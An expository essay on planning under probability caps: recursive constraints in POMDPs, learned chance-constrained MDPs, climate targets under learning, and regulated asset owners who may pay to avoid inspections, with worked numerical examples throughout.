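Many industrial controllers replan at every step, and a planner under a probability cap is liable to change course when it replans. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) requires each new plan to be at least as likely to satisfy the constraints as the previous plan was, given the disturbances so far. The rest of the previous plan always meets this requirement, so a permissible plan always exists. The controller can still look for a better plan, but it can't use any of the violation probability that the previous plan reserved for another branch.

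### The rover and the rocky tunnel

All these methods keep the cap on the whole plan, so they can still allow a large risk after bad news. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, consider this unacceptable for some safety-critical machines. They study planners that can't observe the state directly and must act on a belief, a probability distribution over possible states that is updated as observations arrive.

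A rover has to get through a cave, with a limit of 5 on its expected wheel damage. There is a 50% chance that tunnel A is rocky, and rocks cause damage of 10. Tunnel A earns 12. The rover can avoid it by taking route B, which earns 10 and causes damage of 5. If the rover heads for tunnel A, its sensor reports whether there are rocks ahead, and the report is right 80% of the time. The expected damage in tunnel A is therefore 8 after a report of rocks and 2 otherwise. The average is

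½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5

So a plan to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reports satisfies the limit and earns 12, the best possible. On half of its runs, the rover enters the tunnel even though the expected damage is 8 and it could still turn aside and stay within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They stress that the fault is in the formulation, so a better algorithm for the same problem would not remove it.

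Here a resolute rover earns 12. A naive rover heads for tunnel A, but when the sensor reports rocks, it applies the limit of 5 afresh and turns aside for little reward. In Ho and colleagues' simulation, a planner that re-solved the problem at every step averaged only 6.12. A sophisticated rover foresees that it would turn aside, so it takes route B from the start and earns 10.

### A limit at every belief

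Ho and colleagues' remedy is to require that, after every possible history of actions and observations,

expected cost already incurred + expected cost still to come ≤ limit

They turn this into a remaining budget d, which starts at the limit and changes by the rule

next d = (d − expected cost of the latest action) / γ

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later costs count as much as earlier ones. The expected cost still to come may never exceed d. Unlike risk-to-go, this budget depends only on what the rover has done on its own path, so good news on one branch can't allow more risk on another. The rover has incurred no damage when it receives the sensor's report, so d is still 5. This limit rules out tunnel A after a report of rocks, and the best permissible plan is route B.

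Ho and colleagues prove that, if any plan meets the new constraint, some optimal plan uses no randomisation. A plan that tosses a coin between two actions meets the constraint only if it would do so after either result, so the planner can always just pick the better action. Under the original limit, a safe plan can offset a dangerous one, so the best policy may need to randomise. They also prove that Bellman's principle holds once the planner includes d in the state, and that repeated Bellman updates from a suitable starting point converge to the best reward.

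The ARCS algorithm grows a tree of possible histories, keeps upper and lower bounds on reward and cost at each point, and cuts off branches that can't be part of the best permissible plan. If it finishes, its plan is permissible and within a user-set margin of optimal. For some problems it may never finish.

The new constraint makes free information harmful. If the sensor were broken, the rover would enter tunnel A with an expected damage of exactly 5, which the rule allows, and earn 12. With a working sensor it earns 10, so the sensor's reading is worth −2. Blau's problem therefore also occurs in this formulation, which its designers introduced to make behaviour more sensible.

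Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, which plans once under the original limit, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. The table gives the average reward in each benchmark and, in brackets, the share of runs that broke the recursive constraint.

| Problem | CGCP, planned once | CGCP, re-planned at every step | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover with tunnel A and route B | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
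| Listening for a tiger behind one of two doors | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Collecting rock samples, small map | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Collecting rock samples, medium map | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Collecting rock samples, large map | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

Excluding the tiger problem, where rewards are negative, ARCS earns 2% to 39% less reward than CGCP, which plans once. Ho and colleagues call ARCS's rewards generally competitive, but that seems too favorable for the small and large maps.

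CGCP was not designed to satisfy the recursive constraint, so its high violation rates show how often the two constraints conflict, not how often CGCP failed at its own task. ARCS probably lost some of its reward because of its search, not the constraint. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it no longer restricted the plan, ARCS found a plan worth only 14.9 on the medium map in five minutes, while a standard planner with no constraint found one worth 23.9.

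The re-planning results are the most useful for anyone who expects to reapply a cap as they go. In five of the six problems, re-planning earned less than planning once, and on the small map it also broke the recursive constraint more often.

### Risk already run

Applying a cap afresh at every stage prevents good news on one branch from offsetting bad news on another, but risk from earlier stages can reconnect the branches.

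Suppose a drone has to cross two stretches of country with a cap of 5% on the chance of a crash. A fast route saves 10 minutes on the first stretch and 8 on the second, and each has a 4% risk. The slow routes have none. Taking the fast route twice has a total risk of

4% + 96% × 4% = 7.84%

so the best permissible plan is to go fast and then slow. Once the drone has crossed the first stretch safely, though, the chance of a crash on the second fast route is only 4%. A controller that applies the 5% cap afresh will take it, and the risk of the whole trip becomes 7.84% after all. At the start, 4 of the 5 percentage points belonged to the branch where the drone crashes on the first stretch. When that branch drops out, an updated cap gives those points back. A sophisticated controller foresees this, goes slowly first and fast second, and saves 8 minutes instead of 10.

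Ho and colleagues' budget prevents the reversal because it keeps the 4 points subtracted, leaving 1% for the second stretch. They subtract a risk when the planner runs it and don't change the amount once the outcome is known, much as Machina treated a risk that someone has borne as already consumed. This also lets the rule allow a small probability of a single disaster, which a limit on the actual outcome of every run can't do. The drawback is that the choice of route on the second stretch depends on a danger that has passed.

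The subtraction also lets one unlikely branch restrict the plan for all the others. Suppose the drone learns the wind after the first stretch, and on one day in a thousand every route across the second stretch has a risk of at least 2%. If the drone went fast at first, it has only 1% left, which is too little on such a day. ARCS discards an early action if any situation that might follow has no permissible plan, so it would make the drone start slowly every day. A whole-plan cap would allow the fast start, because those rare days add almost nothing to the total risk. Eisner, Kaplan and Soden's safety-first approach was cautious in the same way as ARCS.

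### Limits on every run

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) extends this approach to a planner who trains in a simulator that may differ from the real world, and who must meet a requirement under the worst model in some set. Ganguly and Ghosh show that the current state is not enough to choose the best action, because the last action may have to make up for what the planner failed to collect earlier. They therefore also add the remaining budget to the state.

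Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, where a run is acceptable only if it has fully met the requirement. At each earlier step, an action is permissible only if every next state that any of the models allows is acceptable. A plan made only of permissible actions meets the requirement on every possible run, so later information cannot put it in violation, and the planner can always ignore a signal.

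The number of simulator samples in Ganguly and Ghosh's guarantee grows with the fifth power of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long may need 100,000 times as many samples. Like Ross and Varadarajan's sample-path limits, this kind of constraint can't express a small tolerance for a single disaster.

### Certifying a cap from data

Most of these methods assume that the planner knows the probabilities. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, drop that assumption for a cap on the chance that some accumulated cost, such as overload on a power line, exceeds an allowance. They build a table of q(s, b, h), the probability of exceeding the allowance from state s at time h if b of it remains. Each entry follows from the next ones:

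q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − cost of a, h + 1)

The sum is over the next states s′. At the final time, q is 1 if the accumulated cost has exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose that 1 unit of the allowance remains and that each of the next two hours has an independent 10% chance of an overload that uses 1 unit. The grid exceeds the allowance only if both hours have an overload, so q is 1%. If the first hour has one, none of the allowance remains and q rises to 10%.

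Since the learner doesn't know the true probabilities, it draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair and keeps every set of probabilities reasonably compatible with the samples. It then fills in the table using the worst of these sets at each step, rounding costs up and the allowance down. With high confidence, the result is an upper bound on the true probability for all the policies it covers at once, so the learner can choose a policy after seeing the data without drawing new samples to check it. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED".

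The main theorem gives the amount of data needed for the chosen policy, with high confidence, to satisfy the cap and earn a reward close to that of the best policy that satisfies it with some margin to spare. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state–action combinations. If the permitted shortfall in reward and the safety margin shrink together, it also grows with the inverse square of their size, so halving both requires about four times as much data. This improves on the best earlier bound, which grew with the square of the number of states. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

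The theorem gives an amount of data that is enough, but it doesn't limit the computation needed, because it assumes a planner that can find a near-optimal policy among those that pass. Lu and Yi show that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof turns the knapsack problem into a planning problem. Each item becomes a step where the planner can take it or leave it, its value becomes a reward, its weight a cost, and the capacity of the bag the allowance. The planning problem is hard even when nothing is random.

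It also covers only policies that don't randomise and problems where each action has a limited number of possible results. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that caps over a whole run generally require randomised policies, and that the best policy may depend on past states as well as the current one.

Lu and Yi's second method does allow randomised policies, but it guarantees only an approximate local optimum. The method then tests the policy on fresh runs. With one constraint, 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, their formula requires about 74,000 runs.

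In a simulated power network with a battery, Lu and Yi allowed at most a 15% chance that overload would exceed a set limit. With 5,000 samples for each state–action combination, their first method found the best policy in all 60 trials. An alternative method kept the average overload to 15% of the limit. This guarantees the cap, because a higher chance of exceeding the limit would push the average above that level, but it is stricter than necessary. The alternative found no acceptable policy with 10,000 samples per combination. With a million, its reward was only 0.2% lower than the first method's, so the first method's main advantage in this test was that it needed far less data.

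Lu and Yi apply the cap only at the start. In the example with two hours left, a policy with a 1% chance of exceeding the allowance easily satisfies a 5% cap, but after an overload in the first hour the chance rises to 10%. An operator who applied the 5% cap again then would want a different policy. The table doesn't prevent this, but it shows the operator in advance what risk the policy will carry in each situation.

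### Which method gives what

The answers for the first two methods assume that the planner accepts the probabilities or allowance that the method carries forward.

| Method | Planner carries out the first plan | Every later stage stays within the original cap | Free information never hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution as part of the state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk-to-go | Yes | No | Yes |
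| Recursive constraint | Yes | Yes, counting risk already run | No |
| Certified cap on the whole run | Only if resolute | No | Only if resolute |
| Limit on the actual outcome of every run | Yes | Yes, but with no tolerance for a single disaster | Yes |

A better algorithm could not change the recursive constraint's "no" in the last column to a "yes". Suppose the cap is above 0% and below 100%, and an act's risk exactly equals it. If the planner learns the truth, that risk becomes either 0% or 100%. Any rule that keeps every later stage within the cap must forbid the act after bad news, even if it was the best act available and the planner would have taken it without the news. Some free information is therefore harmful under any such rule. A penalty on risk avoids this conflict, but only because it sets no cap.

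Consistency alone is also a weak reason to choose a plan. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a plan that no other plan uniformly beats and, under a further assumption, constructs risk measures for each stage that make the plan time-consistent. Someone who can choose the risk measures after choosing the plan can therefore justify a wide range of plans. Chow and Pavone's plan to save whether or not the person wins the lottery is consistent, but it is not the best plan within their own cap. Their formula gives the plan allowances of 16.5% after a win and 31.5% after a loss, and saving is the best choice under each limit.

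## 2011 to 2026: climate targets that become impossible or costly once more is known

A planner with a climate target may wait decades for decisive evidence while carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, whereas a robot gets its next observation within seconds.

The European Union in 2005 and the Copenhagen Accord in 2009 adopted the target of keeping global warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Nobody knows exactly which emissions would achieve this. The main reason is uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Lorenz and colleagues cite an estimate that there would have been some chance of crossing 2°C even if greenhouse gas concentrations had stayed at the levels of the time. They therefore read the target as a cap on a probability. In 2011 a UN climate conference referred to a "likely" chance of staying below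 2°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses that word for a probability of at least 66%. The planner's problem is then

minimise cost subject to P(peak warming > 2°C) ≤ 1/3

Economists call this cost-effectiveness analysis. It takes the target from politics and doesn't require an estimate of the damage that warming would do.

Governments decide in stages, because they review their climate plans every five years and can change course as evidence arrives. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, estimated how much governments might learn. They used a climate model with a known sensitivity to generate artificial observations, then tested how well those observations revealed it. With a true sensitivity of 3°C, observations up to 2050 narrowed the range of likely values by 42%. By 2100 the remaining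 range was about 1.2°C wide if the true sensitivity was low, but 2.9°C wide if it was about 5°C.

Good news should therefore come sooner than bad news. This only partly reassures a planner under an updated cap, because each decade without news of a low sensitivity makes a high one more probable. The retailer who sometimes heard that a day would be quiet had the same problem on days without news.

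### Three possible climates

Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues first published an example in 2011 in which climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 4°C with equal probability. The planner accepts a 50% chance of crossing the threshold and can choose among three policies. The example does not specify the policies' costs, but suppose they are 1, 2 and 5.

| Policy | Stays below the threshold if sensitivity is | Cost | Chance of crossing it, before learning |
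|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2°C | 1 | 2/3 |
| II | 2 or 3°C | 2 | 1/3 |
| III | 2, 3 or 4°C | 5 | 0 |

Without learning, the planner chooses policy II, the cheapest that satisfies the cap, and pays 2. Now suppose the planner learns the true sensitivity before deciding and applies the same cap afresh. Each policy then either certainly stays below the threshold or certainly crosses it, so the planner needs policy I, II or III depending on the news. The expected cost is

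(1 + 2 + 5)/3 ≈ 2.67

Measured as the cost it saves, the value of information is 2 − 2.67 = −0.67. (Lorenz and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which would give a positive number, but they also describe the value as negative.) The value is negative whenever policies I and III together cost more than twice as much as policy II, which is likely if each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. If policy III cost only 2.5, learning would save about 0.17.

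Perfect information raises the planner's expected cost, but it also removes the one-in-three risk the planner had accepted, so the higher cost could be due to a stricter target. The retailer who learned each day's demand also paid more and had fewer failures. Lorenz and colleagues respond with a case of partial learning in which the cost rises but the overall risk stays the same. Sensitivity can take any value, and the evidence only shifts its distribution. With a 50% tolerance, the planner has to protect against every sensitivity up to the median of the current distribution. The median is about 3°C before learning and about 2, 3 or 4°C afterwards. The planner therefore needs the same three policies as before, and the expected cost again rises by a third, from 2 to 2.67. The chance of crossing the threshold is 50% whatever the planner learns, just as it was without learning.

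### After the worst news

Suppose no policy can keep warming below 2°C if climate sensitivity is 4°C. Policy II still satisfies the probability cap before the planner learns the sensitivity. If the planner then learns that it is 4°C, every policy is certain to miss the target. Eisner, Kaplan and Soden found this kind of infeasibility. Raising the threshold to 3 or 4°C could make the target feasible again, but it would abandon the 2°C goal, and learning could still have a negative value.

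The later a planner learns the truth, the more likely it is that the policy then needed will no longer be possible. If the truth becomes known only in 2050, a planner who has followed policy II until then may be unable to switch to policy III. A safety-first planner would therefore have to start with policy III.

Under a whole-plan cap, the planner can choose policy I if sensitivity is 2°C, policy II if it is 3°C, and no abatement if it is 4°C. The total chance of crossing the threshold is 1/3, which is within the cap, and the expected cost falls to (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. Information is valuable again, but the planner does nothing in the case where emissions cause the most warming. This is the same problem as the retailer's empty shelf, and Lorenz and colleagues reject it for the same reason.

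### A price on crossing the threshold

Their alternative is cost-risk analysis, which brings back Jagannathan's trade-off between cost and the probability of violation. The planner chooses emissions before a message m arrives and further emissions for each possible message, so as to

minimise Σₘ P(m) × { w × cost + P(crossing | m) }

The number w is the increase in the probability of crossing that the planner would accept to save one unit of cost. Equivalently, the planner counts risk as a cost equal to λ = 1/w times the probability of crossing. Because this trade-off is linear, the planner maximises expected utility, so free information can't have negative value.

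Suppose λ is 6. Without learning, the totals for policies I, II and III are 5, 4 and 5, so the planner chooses policy II. With perfect information, avoiding the charge of 6 is always worth the cost, so the planner chooses the least strict policy that avoids crossing the threshold, and the average total is 2.67. Learning is worth 4 − 2.67 = 1.33. The planner follows the same policies as under the updated cap, but the totals now include the benefit of never crossing the threshold.

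With λ at 4, policy II is still best before learning, and learning is still valuable. But if sensitivity turns out to be 4°C, policy III costs 5 and avoids a charge of only 4. The planner therefore accepts the charge and, since further warming doesn't increase it, stops abating altogether. This is the same recommendation that made the whole-plan cap unattractive, even though there is no cap here.

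Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Supplement to Operationalizing Climate Targets under Learning*, show the same thing in a full model of the economy and climate. When the simulated planner learned that climate sensitivity was high, its best option was sometimes to accept the constant penalty and let temperatures rise far above 2°C, which Neubersch et al. call sacrificing the climate.

To prevent it, they charged for the amount of warming above 2°C and not for the bare fact of crossing. Suppose that, with a sensitivity of 4°C, warming reaches 5°C without abatement and 4, 3 or 2°C under policies I, II and III. At a charge of 2 per degree above the threshold, the totals are 6, 5, 4 and 5. The planner chooses policy II and stops at 3°C, which misses the target but is much better than giving up. In the full model, the planner maximises

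Σₜ Σₛ p(s) × { U(t, s) − β × max(0, T(t, s) − 2) } × e^(−δt)

Here p(s) is the probability of state of the world s, U is the utility of consumption, T is warming, β is the weight on risk, and δ is the discount rate for later years.

Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, sets out the principle behind this choice, the Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. If past emissions have put the best emissions total out of reach, the planner should choose the lowest total still achievable, not a much higher one. Held argues that the axiom holds for all possible abatement costs only if the penalty is convex, meaning that each further unit of emissions adds at least as much risk as the last. The mildest penalty that meets this condition rises in a straight line above 2°C.

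This changes the original target more than it might seem, because the cap counts peaks of 2.1°C and 5°C as equally bad, while the new penalty counts the second as thirty times worse. The penalty seems closer to what the target's supporters want, but they did not say they wanted this when they adopted the target.

### Getting the price from the target

Somebody still has to choose β. Neubersch and colleagues derived it from the political target in a few steps:

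1. They assumed that nobody would learn anything more about climate sensitivity.
2. They found the best plan for different values of β.
3. They chose the value at which the plan had a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C.
4. They kept that value fixed and let the planner learn.

There were two reasons for calibrating without learning. First, the scientific briefing for the climate negotiations of 2009 and 2010 did not mention that uncertainty might shrink, so the target was presumably a judgement based on what people knew at the time. Second, once planners learn the true sensitivity, they let warming rise to about 2°C in most cases, so a tiny change in the threshold would greatly change the calculated chance of staying below it.

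In this model's main case, learning the exact climate sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 was worth as much as a permanent 0.66% increase in consumption. Under other assumptions about how to value the future, the gain could be as low as 0.15%. At most, it offset about a third of the cost of mitigation. With a strict target, most of the benefit came from being able to emit more if sensitivity was low, whereas with a lax target it came from reducing warming if sensitivity was high. Neubersch and colleagues concluded that these figures supported spending on climate research, which they could not sensibly have judged using a model that gives information a negative value.

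The figures are calculated as if learning were perfect and happened all at once. This is optimistic, because the simulated observations of Bauer and colleagues revealed high sensitivities only slowly. The figures are therefore better evidence that information has a positive value than of how much governments should expect to gain from it.

### When the cap and the price give the same plan

Held (2019) presented cost risk analysis as a dynamically consistent way of making decisions under climate targets. It is consistent because it puts a fixed price on risk, and its constant discount rate rules out the reversals that Strotz described.

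This could have been awkward for climate economics, since the IPCC's 2014 report drew on about a thousand scenarios that relied on cost-effectiveness analysis. Held shows why most of that work may still be valid. The argument assumes that warming depends only on total carbon dioxide emissions, which is roughly true, and that the important investments come well before temperatures peak. Without learning, both methods then reduce to finding the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget. The calibration makes the two budgets equal, so both methods give the same plan.

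The capped and priced plans of Neubersch and colleagues were similar until about 2050. After that, the capped plan increased emissions again as the oceans absorbed carbon dioxide, to keep the chance of crossing 2°C exactly at the limit, while the priced plan let temperatures fall. *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis* (Avakumović, 2025) used a better climate component in the same economic model, which made the results of the two methods equivalent.

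A government that only wants to know what to build over the next few decades can use either method, as long as it ignores learning. The methods differ when the government is deciding whether to pay for better climate observations, or how to respond to them.

### Trouble with the price

Lorenz and colleagues concede that people find it hard to say how much money they would give up to reduce the chance of crossing a threshold. They think it may still be easier than putting a monetary value on each of lost species, migration and the collapse of ice sheets. Calibration instead infers the amount from the target, but this assumes that the negotiators who settled on 2°C and "likely" had weighed that cost against the risk.

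Economists can replace part of the inferred price as they learn more about specific damages. University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes work by Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz that adds estimated losses in agriculture, labour productivity and health. These losses explained 58% of the risk implied by a 2°C target with a 65% chance of success. The rest remains a judgement about unmeasured harms. Lorenz and colleagues had suggested a similar combination in 2011.

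A more basic objection is that the planner may miss the target, because a price does not guarantee that the cap is met. This matters most when governments delay. In scenarios that Held summarises, delay increased the cost of mitigation under cost-effectiveness analysis, because the planner had to catch up. Under cost-risk analysis it reduced the cost, because the planner accepted a lower chance of staying below 2°C. Delay until 2050 increased climate risk three- to fourfold. Cost-risk analysis always gives an answer, but supporters of the target could reasonably see it as a way of gradually giving up the target.

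The result also depends on when the calibration is done. In the example with three climates, any charge for crossing between 3 and 9 makes policy II best before learning. Suppose the planner sets the charge at 6, and new evidence then raises the probability of the lowest sensitivity to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. The 50% cap now permits policy I, which has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold. To make policy I the best choice, the planner would have to cut the charge below 5, even though crossing the threshold is as harmful as before. At a charge of 6, the planner would keep policy II.

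A planner who recalibrates the price after each new assessment is therefore in effect applying the updated cap again. To avoid that, the planner has to keep the price from one particular year and justify relying on what was known then. Held accepts that the target has to specify the calibration date along with the temperature and the probability. The year in which governments adopted the target is a reasonable choice, but they could equally say that they meant the promise to hold on the latest evidence.

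The target doesn't determine the shape of the penalty either. Held proves that, under the carbon-budget assumptions, all admissible penalties, once calibrated, give the same plan when there is no learning. They can give different plans after learning, so a political target alone can't determine the value of information. But in the model that Neubersch and colleagues used, making the penalty rise with up to the fourth power of the excess warming changed the value of learning by no more than 6%.

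Held also found that good news can lead a planner to abandon mitigation. Some estimates give extremely high sensitivities so much probability that expected excess warming grows without limit as the planner considers ever more extreme values. The calibrated price then has to shrink towards zero to reproduce a target with a finite budget. If later evidence rules out the extremes, expected excess warming becomes finite but the price stays close to zero, so the planner abandons mitigation. One of Held's remedies is to stop counting additional warming above some very high temperature, arguing that nobody setting a climate target cares whether the Earth is as hot as Venus or one degree hotter. But this conflicts with the axiom meant to stop planners from giving up after bad news.

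### A target that drifts

Climate policy still uses targets stated as probabilities, and new assessments change what those targets permit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a limit of "well below 2°C", which policy documents often interpret as a 66% to 90% probability of staying below 2°C. Lamboll and Rogelj point out in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C* that reapplying such a probability as uncertainty shrinks allows warming to approach 2°C.

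On the science available in 2015, a 90% chance of staying below 2°C required keeping median peak warming to about 1.54°C, a margin of 0.46°C. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and later halves, a margin of 0.23°C is enough, and the permitted median rises to 1.77°C. With no uncertainty left, it would be 2°C. The effect so far is small, with the permitted median for a 66% chance rising from 1.83 to 1.85°C between the IPCC assessment before the Paris Agreement and the one after it.

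Here, updating the cap makes learning valuable, just as a better forecast allowed the oil company to hold less stock. Lamboll and Rogelj object because they read "well below" as a promise about the temperature itself, not as a margin for uncertainty that should disappear as knowledge improves. They propose instead to fix median warming at a level between 1.65 and 1.8°C.

This would stop the drift, but a limit on the median is still a probability cap. Median warming is at most 1.65°C exactly when the chance of exceeding 1.65°C is at most 50%, the same tolerance as in the example with three climates. If governments reapply the new limit after each assessment, learning can still raise the expected cost, and bad news can still make the limit impossible to meet.

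### One plan for 600 worlds

*Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks* (Gasser, Rezai and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to plan for a temperature cap in advance. Its ex-ante approach applies a single plan to 600 equally probable versions of the Earth system and requires a chosen share of them to stay below the limit. Most researchers instead take what the paper calls the ex-post approach, designing a climate policy as if they knew how the Earth would respond and then testing it against other possibilities.

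For 2°C, an ex-ante plan with a 50% chance of success differed little from the median of the plans made separately for each version of the Earth. It reached net-zero emissions three years earlier and needed an 8% higher carbon price in 2030. For 1.5°C, the ex-ante plan reached net zero 35 years earlier, with a 64% higher price. It also kept removing carbon dioxide from the air long afterwards, as a precaution against versions that warm slowly and peak late. No plan in the model could keep warming below 1.5°C with 95% confidence.

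Gasser and colleagues describe the IPCC's usual process as an inconsistent attempt to do the same. Modellers first choose a carbon budget that should meet a target with a given probability, then recalculate the probability with a separate climate model. Because nothing links the two steps, the final plan may not satisfy the cap.

Their method fixes this for a planner who never learns. They left learning out because the range of estimates for climate sensitivity has narrowed little over six IPCC assessments, and any model of future discoveries would need arbitrary assumptions. They also argue that learning would have to be very fast to affect the carbon price in 2030. That seems right for near-term policy but less so for a plan that includes a century of carbon removal, and they acknowledge that learning would matter in the long term.

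They say that governments could revise the plan as new information becomes available. A government that revised it by applying the same cap again would be a naive planner, because the original plan takes no account of later revisions. Some of those revisions might also be impossible. When Gasser and colleagues planned separately for each version of the Earth, the calculation failed in versions where the target was out of reach.

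They also suggest that the extra carbon price in the ex-ante plan measures the economic value of knowledge. The example with three climates gives a reason to doubt this. The plan made without learning costs 2, while the three plans made with learning cost 2.67 on average, so a planner who reapplied the cap would pay up to 0.67 to avoid learning. Using the median cost with learning, which is also 2, would put the value of knowledge at zero, because the median leaves out how expensive the worst case is.

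## 2017 to 2021: regulated owners who would pay not to inspect

In the climate models, the same planner applies the target and learns. Many safety rules split these roles. A regulator sets the cap, and the owner of a bridge or building decides whether to collect evidence about the structure. AI developers whose own tests can trigger safety obligations face the same decision about their systems.

Pozzi and colleagues raised the problem at a conference in 2017 and worked it out more fully in 2020. In their model, an owner must repair an asset once its probability of failure passes a legal limit. The owner obeys the law and minimises expected costs, but doesn't have to inspect the asset. The owner will sometimes pay to avoid information and sometimes pay far too much for it.

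### A jump in the owner's costs

Let a repair cost 1. If the asset fails, the owner loses 3 and society as a whole loses 10, because other people bear much of the harm. A repair prevents the failure. If the probability of failure is P, the lowest expected costs are

for the owner: min(3P, 1)

for society: min(10P, 1)

Without regulation, the owner would repair only if P were above 1/3, whereas society would want a repair if P were above 1/10. The regulator therefore sets the legal limit at 1/10.

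Without the limit, the owner's expected cost rises in a straight line as P increases to 1/3, then stays flat. The cost curve is concave, meaning it bends only downward. It is the ferry operator's curve turned upside down, because it shows costs instead of earnings. As with the ferry, free evidence can't make the owner worse off on average.

The owner's expected cost rises to 0.3 of the cost of a repair at the legal limit of P = 10%. Above the limit the owner has to repair, so the expected cost jumps by 0.7 to 1.

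Suppose an asset has a 9% probability of failure, and a free test would change that to either 7% or 11%, with equal chances. Without the test, the owner expects to lose 0.27. With it, the expected cost is

½ × 0.21 + ½ × 1 = 0.605

so the test is worth −0.335. Another owner has an asset at 11%, and a test would change that to 9% or 13%. This owner already has to repair, at a cost of 1. The test offers an even chance of escape and lowers the expected cost to ½ × 0.27 + ½ × 1 = 0.635, so it is worth 0.365.

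| Probability before the test | Probability after the test | Value to the owner with no limit | Value to the owner with a 10% limit | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7% or 11% | 0 | −0.335 | 0.05 |
| 11% | 9% or 13% | 0 | 0.365 | 0.05 |

Society would gain 0.05 from either test. The first owner would pay more than six times that to avoid one, and the second would pay more than seven times that to get one.

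The first owner can't solve the problem by ignoring a bad result. Pozzi and colleagues compare the limit to a team of policemen who close a building when its probability of failure gets too high. The police will come even if the owner ignores the test, because the rule depends on what people believe about the building. If a rule instead imposed a cost only when the building was damaged, the owner could include that cost in the calculation and free information would still be harmless.

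### What an inspection is worth

In the main worked case of the 2020 paper, a sensor's readings average 1 for an intact asset and 2 for a damaged one, with a standard deviation of 1. If the asset is right at the 10% limit, any reading above 1.5 takes it over. This happens with 31% of intact assets and 69% of damaged ones. The owner's expected cost with the sensor is therefore

0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.31 × 3 ≈ 0.44

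The first two terms are the cost of repairs, and the third is the cost of failures that the sensor misses. An owner just under the limit would expect to lose only 0.3 without the sensor, so the reading is worth −0.14. An owner just over the limit would have to spend 1, so the reading is worth 0.56. Society would value it at about 0.34 in both cases, and an owner with no legal limit would value it at about 0.01.

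A less accurate sensor makes the owner under the limit more reluctant to inspect. As the readings become almost uninformative, the two values approach −0.35 and 0.35, half the jump in each direction, because even a tiny change in probability can move the asset across the limit. With lopsided evidence, the value can approach the full 0.7, as it did for the retailer who heard nothing on most days.

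The general formula for the jump, in units of the repair cost, is

1 − (legal limit / owner's own threshold)

which here is 1 − 0.1/0.333 = 0.7. There is no jump if the owner and the regulator agree about when to repair. If the legal limit is far stricter than the owner's own threshold, the jump is close to the cost of a whole repair.

A perfect inspection does no harm in this example. An owner who knew that the asset would fail would repair it, since failure costs three times as much as repair. When the probability of failure is just under the limit, perfect information lowers the expected cost from 0.3 to 0.1. Perfect information harmed Blau's retailer because the retailer's accounts left out the cost of a shortage. Owners who lose a lot from a failure should therefore object mainly to unreliable tests, though most real inspections are unreliable to some degree.

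An imperfect source of information can still be valuable when the repair threshold is fixed. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) simulates a two-span bridge over 50 years as its middle support deteriorates. The operator repairs the bridge whenever its estimated failure rate reaches a threshold chosen to minimise costs when visual inspections are the only evidence. With the same threshold, continuous monitoring was worth about 111,000 euros. But much of this value seems to come from replacing the visual inspections, which cost 20,000 euros each and would otherwise take place every five years. In one run with no repairs, nine skipped inspections account for the whole saving of 113,000 euros. The operator would save that money under almost any repair rule, so the example is weak evidence about whether owners want to know the condition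 of their bridges.

### When the decision repeats

Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation in sequential decision making under epistemic constraints*, extended the analysis to owners who repeatedly make maintenance decisions without observing the asset's condition directly. The usual methods assume that the owner follows the cheapest policy. A regulated owner doesn't, so Li and Pozzi used a method that can also evaluate suboptimal policies. They distinguished the value of collecting information now from the value of continuing to collect it, and showed how avoidance and overvaluation can arise with both.

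These two values can have opposite signs. Suppose an ageing asset has a 9% risk this year and an 11% risk next year, a repair lasts one year, and each year's reading is relevant only to that year's risk. If the readings are like the two tests in the table, a two-year monitoring contract is worth −0.335 + 0.365 = 0.03. The owner would accept the contract but would much rather switch the sensors on only in the second year, when the law already requires a repair. A regulator who saw only the second year might think that owners want to inspect.

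### Bringing the owner's costs into line

Pozzi and colleagues' main remedy is to change what the owner pays. If F is an extra charge on the owner when the asset fails and R is a subsidy for repairing it, the owner will repair above 10% if

(1 − R) / (3 + F) = 0.1

Many combinations satisfy this equation.

| Scheme | Charge on failure | Subsidy for repair | Owner's value of an inspection, as a share of society's |
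|---|---|---|---|
| Charge only | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Subsidy only | 0 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Self-financing mix | 4.02 | 0.30 | 70% |

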